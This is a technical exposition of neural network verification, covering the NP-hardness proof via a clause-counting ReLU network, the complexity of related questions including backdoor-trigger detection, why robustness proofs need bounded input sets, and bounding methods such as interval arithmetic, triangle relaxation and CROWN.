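The usual proof that verification is NP-hard shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a logical formula. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Satisfying the formula therefore means making every clause true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices.

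Wurm turns any such formula into a ReLU network that counts true clauses. The network has one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For a variable p with input z, four ReLUs in the first hidden layer compute the values of the two literals:

value of p = 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1)
value of not-p = 2·max(0, ½ − z) − 2·max(0, −z)

The value of p is 0 up to z = ½, then rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value of not-p is 1 up to z = 0, then falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there. At most one of the two is positive, and at z = ½ both are 0.

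For each clause, the network adds up the values of the three literals. Two ReLUs in the second hidden layer then cap this sum s at 1:

value of the clause = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

The output node adds up the clause values and applies a ReLU, which doesn't change the sum because it is never negative. Including that ReLU, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + 2m + 1 ReLUs.

For example, the formula (p or q or r) and (not-p or not-q or r) gives a network with 17 ReLUs. The table shows the network's output at several inputs, and at the same inputs with each value rounded to 0 or 1 (½ rounds down).

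| Input (p, q, r) | p or q or r | not-p or not-q or r | Output | Rounded input | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is exactly the number of true clauses. No fractional input gives a higher output than the best 0/1 input, because rounding never lowers the output. Suppose a clause is false after rounding. If it contains p, then p rounded to 0, so z was at most ½ and the value of p was already 0. If it contains not-p, then z was above ½ and the value of not-p was already 0. All three literals therefore had the value 0 before rounding, and so did the clause. Every other clause contributes at most 1 before rounding and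 exactly 1 afterwards.

The highest output is therefore m if some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, and at most m − 1 if none does. Let X contain all inputs whose coordinates are between 0 and 1, and let Y contain all outputs up to m − ½. The claim that every input in X gives an output in Y is true exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. In the example, the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5, and the input (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample.

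The formula (p or p or p) and (not-p or not-p or not-p) requires p to be both true and false. Its network outputs 1 at z = 0, falls to 0 at z = ½ and returns to 1 at z = 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the claim is true. If we treat the output as the score of one class and give another class the constant score m − ½, the resulting classifier has a decision boundary only if the formula can be satisfied. Even deciding whether a boundary exists is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

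The cap on each clause makes the problem hard. Without it, the network would count true literals, and we could maximise the output by giving each variable whichever value makes more of its literals true. We can find a linear classifier's worst score in a box the same way, by choosing each input separately. With the cap, a second true literal in a clause adds nothing, so the best value for one variable depends on the values of the others.

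Katz and colleagues gave the first proof, in 2017, also by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange, expanding on their conference paper *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), found and repaired two flaws in it. One was that the proof failed to rule out fractional inputs. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues had added ReLUs to compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. For example, when ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the result is 0. Sälzer and Lange instead used max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

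The hardness of verification doesn't depend on unusual weights. For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem remains NP-hard even if −c, 0 and d are the only weights and biases allowed.

### Why a counterexample is easier to check than its absence

Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, and the work is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Katz and colleagues argued from this that the problem is in NP, but they did not rule out the possibility that every counterexample needs numbers with exponentially many digits, which would take too long even to write down. Sälzer and Lange also repaired this flaw.

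Sälzer and Lange start from the pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off. For a given pattern, finding a counterexample that produces it is a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits, so every false property has a counterexample short enough to check in polynomial time.

No comparable shortcut is known for proving that no counterexample exists. For a linear classifier on a polytope, one weighted sum of the constraints proves that the score stays positive. Such a proof also works within a single linear region of a deep network, but a complete proof may need one for each of exponentially many regions, unless it can rule out many of them together. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. If every true property had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP and coNP would be the same class,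 which most complexity theorists doubt. Verifiers that print checkable proofs, as the contest's organisers want, may therefore need to print extremely long ones in the worst case.

### Backdoors and uncertain weights

Wurm classifies several other questions, most of them with the help of the clause-counting network:

| Question about a ReLU network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some input in X violate the specification? | NP-complete |
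| Does it compute the same function as another given network? | coNP-complete |
| Is its output monotone in a chosen input? | coNP-complete |
| Is its output independent of certain secret inputs? | coNP-complete |
| Can some trigger, built from finitely many values, force a chosen class? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can weights within given tolerances, with some input in X, violate the specification? | ∃ℝ-complete |

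An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by tampering with its training data. The network then behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, in which case it always returns the class the attacker chose. Detecting a backdoor requires deciding whether some setting of the patch forces that class for every setting of the other inputs.

In Wurm's proof, the patch contains the inputs for some of the formula's variables, and the attacker's class wins when at least one clause is false. A trigger is then a choice of truth values for those variables that makes the formula false whatever values the other variables take. Checking one proposed trigger is a verification problem, and there can be exponentially many to try. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no polynomial-time method can always determine whether a trigger exists,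 even with instant answers to every verification query.

The proof requires the patch inputs to take only finitely many values. Otherwise, an attacker could set an input to ½, which makes a literal and its negation both 0. For example, the clause (u or not-u or u) is always true, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. But setting u to ½ gives an output of 0 and forces the attacker's class. Wurm suggests this may be why methods that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The evidence for this explanation is a single constructed formula, and it is unknown whether the continuous problem is equally hard.

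Uncertain weights make verification hard even without ReLUs. Weights can be uncertain because memory faults can change them, or because analogue chips store every weight slightly imprecisely. Stacked affine layers reduce to one affine function of the input only when the weights are fixed. If two layers multiply a number x by w₁ and then by w₂, the output w₂w₁x is a product of unknowns. Wurm shows that networks of this kind can encode systems of equations of the form uv = 1 and u + v = w.

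The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. The hardness persists even if the tolerances shrink as a fixed power of the number of weights. The proof needs some pairs of connections to share a weight, which is common in image networks. Wurm leaves open the case in which every connection has its own weight.

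### Worst cases and trained networks

Training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a difficult logical formula, so trained networks could be much easier to verify than the worst case. Their region counts give some support for this.

A network with n inputs and a single hidden layer of N ReLUs, with weights in general position, has C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i ReLUs out of N. This is about Nⁿ/n! when N is much larger than n. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for N at least n, a randomly initialised deep network has on average at most (TN)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume. This formula does not include the number of layers, and T is a constant that depends on the typical steepness of the network and the spread of its biases.

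Training could in principle increase T, so the evidence that the estimate holds for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 ReLUs to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where more regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training, and training never raised the count by more than a small factor. They found similar results for MNIST networks when they counted regions along lines and planes through the input space.

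Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate clusters of points, then counted every region of each network. Networks with four layers of 16 ReLUs averaged about 624,000 regions for four inputs and 5.03 million for five. A single layer of 64 ReLUs would have 679,121 and 8.3 million, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) on/off combinations of 64 ReLUs. These deep networks therefore had no more regions than shallow ones with as many ReLUs.

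However, the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi stopped their search after 8 million regions for a network with eight inputs and 128 ReLUs, trained to predict house prices. The single-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions for those numbers of inputs and ReLUs. For 784 inputs and 10,000 ReLUs, it gives roughly 10¹²⁰⁰, which is a tiny fraction of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but too many for a verifier to visit one by one.

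A verifier may not have to visit every linear region. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. The number of regions still seems to affect running time. Plate and colleagues simplified three trained networks to reduce their number of regions, then used them in an optimization problem from chemical engineering. The solver needed 40 to 50 per cent less time, and the results stayed within 1 per cent of the original. Their method also removes ReLUs, so the lower region count may not account for the whole reduction in time.

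The worst case would also matter less if hard networks depended on exact coincidences among their weights, which a slight random change would destroy. Hard problems for the simplex method for linear programming are fragile in this way. The method takes exponential time on certain carefully built problems, but polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to their numbers.

Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that noise does not help in the same way here. An adversary chooses a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every such network, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which few complexity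 theorists think possible.

In Wurm's network, the highest outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas may differ by only 1, and in a large network the combined effect of noise on all the weights could hide this gap. Soltanalian instead uses formulas in which either all m clauses can be true together or at most nine tenths of them can. Johan Håstad proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The highest output of Soltanalian's network is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together, so it is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between m/3 and 0.3m is m/60 from each.

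The number of weights also grows in proportion to m, the number of clauses, but noise at this level shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). The proof uses only formulas with at least 64 clauses, so this probability is below 0.04 per cent.

The hardness therefore doesn't depend on exact coincidences, but this does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that it does. Training a network is quite different from adding a little noise to one that an adversary designed. The theorem also doesn't rule out polynomial-time verification when the number of inputs is fixed, when only a limited number of ReLUs can switch within the input region, or when training has produced large enough margins.

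## Why a proof needs a stated set of inputs

There are three reasons to limit a proof to a stated set of inputs. First, it is nearly always false that no small change to any input alters the predicted class, although this is a natural specification to want. Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle whether any ReLU network meets its specification, but it cannot prove a false one. Second, many possible inputs have no correct answer. Third, most methods for bounding a network need finite limits on the inputs to start from. Each reason rests on different assumptions and has its own exceptions.

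### Robustness at every input is false

A classifier that assigns more than one class can't give the same class to every two inputs within distance r of each other, for any fixed r above 0, if the input set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A box and the whole space both meet this condition. If x and y have different classes, the line between them can be divided into steps no longer than r. The two ends of at least one step must then have different classes, even though they are within r of each other.

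The walk works for any rule that assigns classes, whether it is a linear model, a deep network, a decision tree or a person sorting pictures. A smaller r only means more steps. We can even find a point whose robust radius is zero by repeatedly halving the line. Whatever class the midpoint has, at least one half has ends in different classes, so we keep that half and repeat. The halves close in on a single point, and every ball around it contains inputs of different classes.

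The input set only has to be connected, meaning all in one piece, and doesn't need to contain straight lines. If the claim were true, every input of one class would be more than r away from every input of the other classes. The set would then split into two parts with a gap between them, which is impossible for a connected set.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a one-input linear classifier. They trained it on five examples, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. It labels all five correctly. Its prediction changes at about 0.6946, so a walk from 0.4 to 0.7 in steps of 0.001 changes class between 0.694 and 0.695. The example at 0.7 has a robust radius of 0.0054, while the other four have radii of at least 0.29.

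The prediction is constant within 0.005 of 0.7, even though the boundary lies just outside that short interval. On the five examples, the certified accuracy is 100 per cent at radius 0.005 and 80 per cent at radius 0.1. The walk refutes only the claim that the classifier is robust on all inputs at once. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier, and that any network declared robust in the annual verification contest is not robust. They are right, however, that proofs around sampled points do not cover the points in between.

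The exceptions can also be common. Suppose a linear classifier calls a 784-pixel image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5. An image's L-infinity radius is then the distance of its average from 0.5. If every pixel is uniformly random between 0 and 1, about 95 per cent of images have an average within 0.02 of 0.5, so changing each pixel by about five brightness levels is enough to flip their class. Pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black, so their averages are far from 0.5.

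### Escapes from the argument

If inputs are discrete and the radius is smaller than the step between neighbouring values, the claim holds trivially because each ball contains only its centre. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that the problem returns once the radius reaches the size of a step. For example, stored images usually have 256 brightness levels per pixel, so we can turn any image into any other in at most 255 moves, each changing every pixel by at most one level. If a classifier uses more than one class, it therefore gives different classes to some pair of images that no person could tell apart.

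A gap between the classes also avoids this problem. If the inputs of interest form a separate clump for each class, the walk from one class to another has to leave the input set. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two points with different classes can both be robust at radius r only if they are more than 2r apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would need both classes. Conversely, if points with different labels in a finite list are always more than 2r apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of its nearest listed point is robust at radius r around each listed point.

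The MNIST images form a finite list, so some classifier is robust around every one of them at any radius below half the distance between the closest pair of different digits. Training may not find that classifier, and the guarantee covers only the listed images. The images that people could draw may have no gap between different digits. For example, a 3 gradually becomes an 8 as its open ends extend inwards. If every stage counts as a legitimate input, the label must change somewhere along the way, whether a person or a classifier assigns it.

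A classifier can also refuse to answer near its boundary. Leino and colleagues call such a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within r of each other get the same class or at least one of them gets a refusal. The walk then has to cross a strip of refusals too wide for a single step. An ordinary classifier can be made globally robust by letting it answer only where it predicts the same class everywhere within r/2. If two answered inputs are within r of each other, their midpoint is within r/2 of both, so all three have the same class. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes a similar classifier that answers inside a set where it is known to be stable and refuses outside it. In effect, refusing moves the input constraint into the model.

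A classifier that can refuse may leave ordinary inputs unanswered. With r = 0.1, the one-input classifier would refuse everything between about 0.645 and 0.745, including its own training example at 0.7. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, show for two classes that more robustness means worse performance on unaltered inputs, however one chooses the region of refusals. An attacker can also still turn an answer into a refusal, because the walk applies to the boundary between answering and refusing. However, refusing can help against very large changes. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies attackers who can move an input's features any distance, but only in certain random directions. It gives a negative result for classifiers that always answer and proves robustness guarantees for ones that may refuse.

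One can also weaken the claim instead of changing the classifier. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the classifier is confident about both. Its example is a classifier with one input x and the scores x and 0. A standard formula converts these scores into a confidence of eˣ/(eˣ + 1) in the first class, which reaches 75 per cent at x ≈ 1.1. By symmetry, confidence in the second class reaches 75 per cent at x ≈ −1.1. Two inputs that get different classes with at least 75 per cent confidence are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the claim is true for r = 1.5 on the entire real line.

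If only one of the two inputs has to be confident, the claim is false at the same threshold, because 1.1 and −0.4 have different classes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) searches for the lowest confidence at which such a one-sided claim becomes true. For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula for the robust radius shows that the score has to be further than rD from zero, where D is the dual norm of the weights. In the example, D is 1, so the threshold is a score of 1.5, or a confidence of about 82 per cent.

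The walk doesn't apply to properties that don't require the class to stay the same. If an input's weight in a linear score is at least 0, raising that input never lowers the score anywhere in the space. In the small two-ReLU network, the score of class 0 is a + b + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. The slopes of that network's margin have an L1 norm of at most 4, so an L-infinity change of r moves the margin by at most 4r anywhere in the plane. Katz and colleagues defined global robustness as a limit on score changes of this kind. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in the scores can still change the class, which is true near the boundary.

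Such properties can still be false for other reasons. Wurm notes that a network's output almost always depends on a secret input if the secret correlated with anything in the training data, though usually too little to matter. A specification of independence therefore needs to allow small differences in the output more than it needs to limit the inputs.

### Inputs with no correct answer

Proving that an output is correct requires knowing the correct output, and most arrays of pixels don't have one. An MNIST-sized grid with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. If eight billion people each wrote a billion digits, the L-infinity balls of radius 0.1 around the images of those digits would contain at most about 10¹³⁵⁸ images. Nearly all the others look like television static, and labeling one of them a 7 is neither right nor wrong.

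Goodfellow and Papernot compare machine learning models to compilers, which have undefined behaviour for some inputs. They argue that verifying a model first requires defining its legal inputs, which are those it should classify correctly.

One reply is that static does have a correct answer, which is to refuse to classify it. *Playing it Safe* (2019) reports that classifiers trained to refuse doubtful inputs usually refuse pure noise as well. But someone still has to specify where digits end and noise begins, which is as hard as defining the legal images. The paper's result is also experimental, so the refusal of noise would still need to be proved.

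The argument is much weaker when the inputs are measurements. In ACAS Xu, every combination of distance, angles and speeds within the physical limits describes a situation in which some advisories are better than others. The case is less clear for records about people, because some combinations of values contradict each other, but a requirement can still make sense for records that will never occur. Wurm gives the example of credit scoring, where regulation can require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. One can check this without first deciding which applicants are realistic.

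Security also limits which inputs a proof can leave out. Goodfellow and Papernot say that a security guarantee has to cover unusual inputs made by an attacker. Excluding static from X doesn't stop anyone from submitting it. If a lock opens whenever a model assigns a camera image to a certain class, we can require that static never open the lock, even though static has no true class. We therefore can't prove that a model is correct on every input, since some inputs have no correct answer, but we can still make other claims about those inputs.

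### Bounds that need finite limits

Many verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound on the input to every ReLU, starting from the bounds on the network's own inputs and working through the layers. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps a range for each number and ignores how the numbers depend on each other.

The clause-counting network computes the value of a variable as 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every real z. Interval arithmetic finds this range only if z has tight limits:

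| Range of z | 2·max(0, z − ½) | 2·max(0, z − 1) | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −10 to 10 | 0 to 19 | 0 to 18 | −18 to 19 |
| All real numbers | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | None |

Other verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a common translation. If a ReLU has input z and output y, and z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the program adds a switch d that is 0 or 1, with these constraints:

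y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The constraints force y = z when d = 1, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when d = 0. Both l and u must be finite. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares two verifiers of this type. NSVerify needs a constant as the limit, while MIPVerify first computes limits for each neuron. A constant that is too small makes the verifier unsound. If u is 5 but z can reach 10, the program has no solution for inputs that make z greater than 5, so the verifier misses any counterexamples among them. When the inputs are unbounded, a ReLU's input usually is too, and no constant is large enough.

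Very large limits are sound but make the program hard to solve. Solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values, which allows outputs above the true ReLU. A ReLU whose input is 0 can then output as much as 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, and as much as 50 with limits of −100 and 100. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) assumes a bounded input region and calls limits on the variables "absolutely essential" for reasonable bounds.

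Only some methods have this weakness, and even they can prove some properties without limits on the inputs. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so interval arithmetic proves that a + b + 0.5, where a and b are ReLU outputs, is at least 0.5 over the whole plane. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes encoding a network as a logical formula. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the formula can state that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z, which requires no limits on z. Other methods bound how fast the output changes instead of how large it gets. Leino and colleagues multiply one number per layer to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole space, but this bound is usually too large to be useful for networks trained in the ordinary way.

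### When a constraint is unnecessary or doesn't help

Exact methods can answer some questions over the whole input space. Solving a linear program in each linear region works even if some regions are unbounded, because it either finds the highest output in the region or shows that there is none. Froese and colleagues use this method to decide whether the output is ever positive, whether it is always zero and whether it takes every real value. The running time is polynomial if the number of layers and the input dimension are fixed.

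It is easy to check whether the output of a network with one input and one output takes every real value, however many layers the network has. The unbounded domain makes this easier, because only the network's behaviour at very large positive and negative inputs matters. The test is to set all the biases to zero and run the network at 1 and at −1. The original network takes every real value exactly when one result is positive and the other is negative.

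Conversely, limiting the inputs to a bounded region can leave a problem just as hard. The clause-counting network, for example, has the same highest output over the box from 0 to 1 as over all real inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four ReLUs per layer. The difficulty comes from the number of layers. With one ReLU per layer, verification takes polynomial time.

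Making the region smaller may not help either. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive remains hard when all the biases are zero. Multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Any input with a positive output can be scaled down to fit in any box around zero, however small, without changing the sign of its output, so the problem is as hard on a tiny box as on the whole space.

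A bounding method can fail even when the inputs have finite limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that every ReLU network that classifies three points on a line has a valid robustness specification that interval arithmetic cannot prove. They also study points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly at radius 0.5, but interval arithmetic can never prove this for nine or more.

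In practice, even "global" robustness usually has a bounded domain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* defines it over a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Such a box can span the full normalised range of every input, as it did when TwoSafe, the tool introduced in *Differential Zonotopes*, analysed a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. TwoSafe proved in 1.4 seconds that no change of up to 0.001 per reading alters a prediction made with more than 60 per cent confidence.

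For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, the same claim was still undecided after two hours, even though the box was smaller. Raising the confidence threshold to 70 per cent allowed a proof in 6,742 seconds, and raising it to 99 per cent cut the time to 182 seconds. The size of the input region is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof will take. The activity network may have been easier to verify partly because its training penalised large weights.

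### Three roles of a constraint

An input constraint can make a property true, make it meaningful or make it cheap to check. These effects are independent, as some examples show:

| Constraint and claim | Makes it true? | Makes it meaningful? | Makes it cheaper to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ x₁, for the claim that 2x₁ − x₂ is positive when x₁ is from 0.2 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1 | Yes | It already was | No, it requires a linear program |
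| z from 0 to 1, for the claim that a variable's value is between 0 and 1 | It already was | It already was | Yes, interval arithmetic is enough |
| Only images that people recognise as digits, for the claim that every label is correct | Perhaps | Yes | No, because no formula describes these images |
| A small box around zero, for the claim that a network without biases never has a positive output | No | It already was | No, in the worst case |
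| A small ball around a picture of a 7, for the claim that the label is always 7 | Often | Yes | Usually |

The small ball can serve all three purposes, which helps explain why local robustness is the most studied property. But the purposes call for different sizes. A smaller ball makes the claim more likely to be true and usually reduces the computation needed to prove it. However, Goodfellow and Papernot point out that the region where the class should stay the same is presumably larger than these balls and less regular in shape.

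Readers cannot tell from a proof why someone chose its constraint. If x₁ and x₂ are a day's highest and lowest temperatures, scaled from 0 to 1, then every genuine input satisfies x₂ ≤ x₁, and the proof in the table's first row covers them all. If an engineer added the constraint only because the verifier had found a counterexample at (0.2, 1), the proof is just as valid, but the system can still receive that input and fail.

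## How a small input region makes a network easier to bound

A ReLU network is hard to verify because its ReLUs can switch on or off as the input changes. In a small region around one input, most of them usually don't switch, so the network has few linear pieces there. A verifier can often bound its output with little or no search.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to compare the main methods by hand:

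f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0.5), f is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The claim is that f stays above 0 throughout the L-infinity ball of radius r around this point. For r up to 0.5, the lowest value of f in the ball is 1 − 2r, so the claim is true for every r below 0.5. It fails at r = 0.5 because the ball contains (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1 and f is 0.

### Stable neurons

Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two ReLUs. They equal 1.5 and 0.5 at the centre, and each can move by up to 2r within the ball. The first ReLU therefore stays on until r exceeds 0.75, and the second until r exceeds 0.25. A ReLU neuron is called stable if it provably stays on or provably stays off throughout the input region, and unstable otherwise.

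At r = 0.1, z₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and z₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are stable and f = z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ throughout the ball. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers then gives the exact minimum, 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

In a larger network, a verifier can delete every neuron that stays off, because its output is always 0. A neuron that stays on passes its input through unchanged, so the verifier can merge it into the next affine layer. If all neurons are stable, the network reduces to a single affine function. If k are unstable, there are at most 2ᵏ on/off patterns to check, each with one linear program. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that making one more neuron stable halves this worst-case number. If 280 of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were stable in some region, at most about a million patterns would remain.

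If an input puts no ReLU exactly at its switching point, every neuron is stable within some ball around that input, though the ball may be too small to be useful. An input on a switching surface has no such ball. In a network without biases, for example, every switching surface passes through zero, so shrinking a box around zero doesn't make the network easier to verify.

### Interval bounds

To find out which neurons are stable, a verifier needs lower and upper bounds on the input to each one. In the first layer, these inputs are affine functions of x, so the exact bounds are easy to compute. Deeper neurons receive the outputs of other ReLUs, and computing their exact bounds can be as hard as solving the original problem.

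Interval arithmetic, also known as interval bound propagation, bounds these neurons with little computation too. For an affine layer, it adds up the smallest possible contribution of each input to get a lower bound, and the largest to get an upper bound. For a ReLU, it turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). At r = 0.1, the output of the first ReLU is at least 1.3 and that of the second is at most 0.7, so f is at least 0.6. This proves the claim, but the bound is below the true minimum of 0.8 because it combines a low value of x₁ in the first ReLU with a high value of x₁ in the second, and no single input has both.

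The interval bound for this network is 1 − 4r, which is positive only for r below 0.25. At r = 0.4 the bound is −0.6, while the true minimum is 0.2. A negative lower bound means only that intervals cannot prove the claim, which may still be true.

Zonotopes are sets that keep some of the information that intervals discard. They represent every number in the network as a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so a change in x₁ affects both ReLUs in the same way. A worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* shows that this calculation is exact for a stable neuron, while an unstable one adds a new unknown for the error. Smaller regions therefore produce fewer error terms as well as shorter ranges.

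### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the points (z, max(0, z)) form a bent line. The smallest convex set that contains this line is a triangle. If y stands for the neuron's output, three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation replaces every unstable ReLU with these inequalities. Minimizing the output under them takes one linear program, however many unstable neurons there are. The result is a sound lower bound, because each triangle contains every pair of input and output values that its ReLU can produce. The triangles also contain other pairs, so the bound may be lower than the network's true minimum.

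At r = 0.4, the first ReLU is still stable, but z₂ runs from −0.3 to 1.3. The triangle's upper edge is 1.3(z₂ + 0.3)/1.6 = 0.8125z₂ + 0.24375. Subtracting this from z₁ gives

f ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

Both weights are positive, so the right-hand side is lowest at the corner (0.6, 0.1), where it equals 0.05. The relaxation therefore proves the claim where intervals could not. At r = 0.45 its bound is −0.1, which does not prove the claim even though it is still true.

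| Radius | Range of z₂ | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.4 to 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The triangle bound is exact up to r = 0.25, while both neurons are stable. Beyond that radius it is 1.25 − 3r, so its error grows steadily with r, and it no longer proves the claim once r reaches about 0.417.

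In deeper networks, loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in later layers. Suppose another layer applies a ReLU to f. At r = 0.4, that neuron is always on. The triangle lower bound of 0.05 proves this, but with the interval lower bound of −0.6, the neuron would appear unstable.

### Backward linear bounds

Solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long in a large network. CROWN, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical to a method called DeepPoly, uses only one lower and one upper line for each unstable ReLU. It starts at the output and works backwards:

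1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. To find a lower bound, replace each unstable ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, and each one that has a positive weight with its lower line.
3. Substitute the affine layer that computes the inputs to these ReLUs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the network's own inputs remain, then apply the dual-norm formula.

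For the example at r = 0.4, the second ReLU has a negative weight, so CROWN uses the triangle's upper edge and gets the same affine function. That function equals 0.85 at the centre and its weights have an L1 norm of 2, so the bound is again 0.85 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.05. Collecting the terms before bounding them cancels most of x₁'s effect, which interval arithmetic would count twice. To get the range of each hidden neuron, a verifier can run the same backward calculation with that neuron as the output.

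The upper line is the triangle's upper edge. The lower line is y ≥ λz, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1, though simple versions use only 0 or 1. The choice of λ can greatly affect the bound. For the lowest value of max(0, z₂) at r = 0.4, λ = 1 gives −0.3, while λ = 0 gives the exact answer, 0. The triangle relaxation keeps both of these lower lines, so it is never less precise than CROWN with the same ranges. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and a verifier can process many regions at the same time.

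### Splitting the unstable neurons

Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* covers complete and approximate methods separately. Complete methods solve a system of constraints, while approximate methods enclose the possible outputs in simpler sets. The most successful complete verifiers now use both.

In the mixed-integer encoding, only unstable neurons need a switch d (1 for on, 0 for off), because a linear equation describes a stable one. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes, the number of unstable neurons therefore determines the number of combinations the solver may have to search. In the example at r = 0.45, z₂ lies between −0.4 and 1.4, and only the second neuron needs a switch:

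y ≥ 0, y ≥ z₂, y ≤ 1.4d, y ≤ z₂ + 0.4(1 − d).

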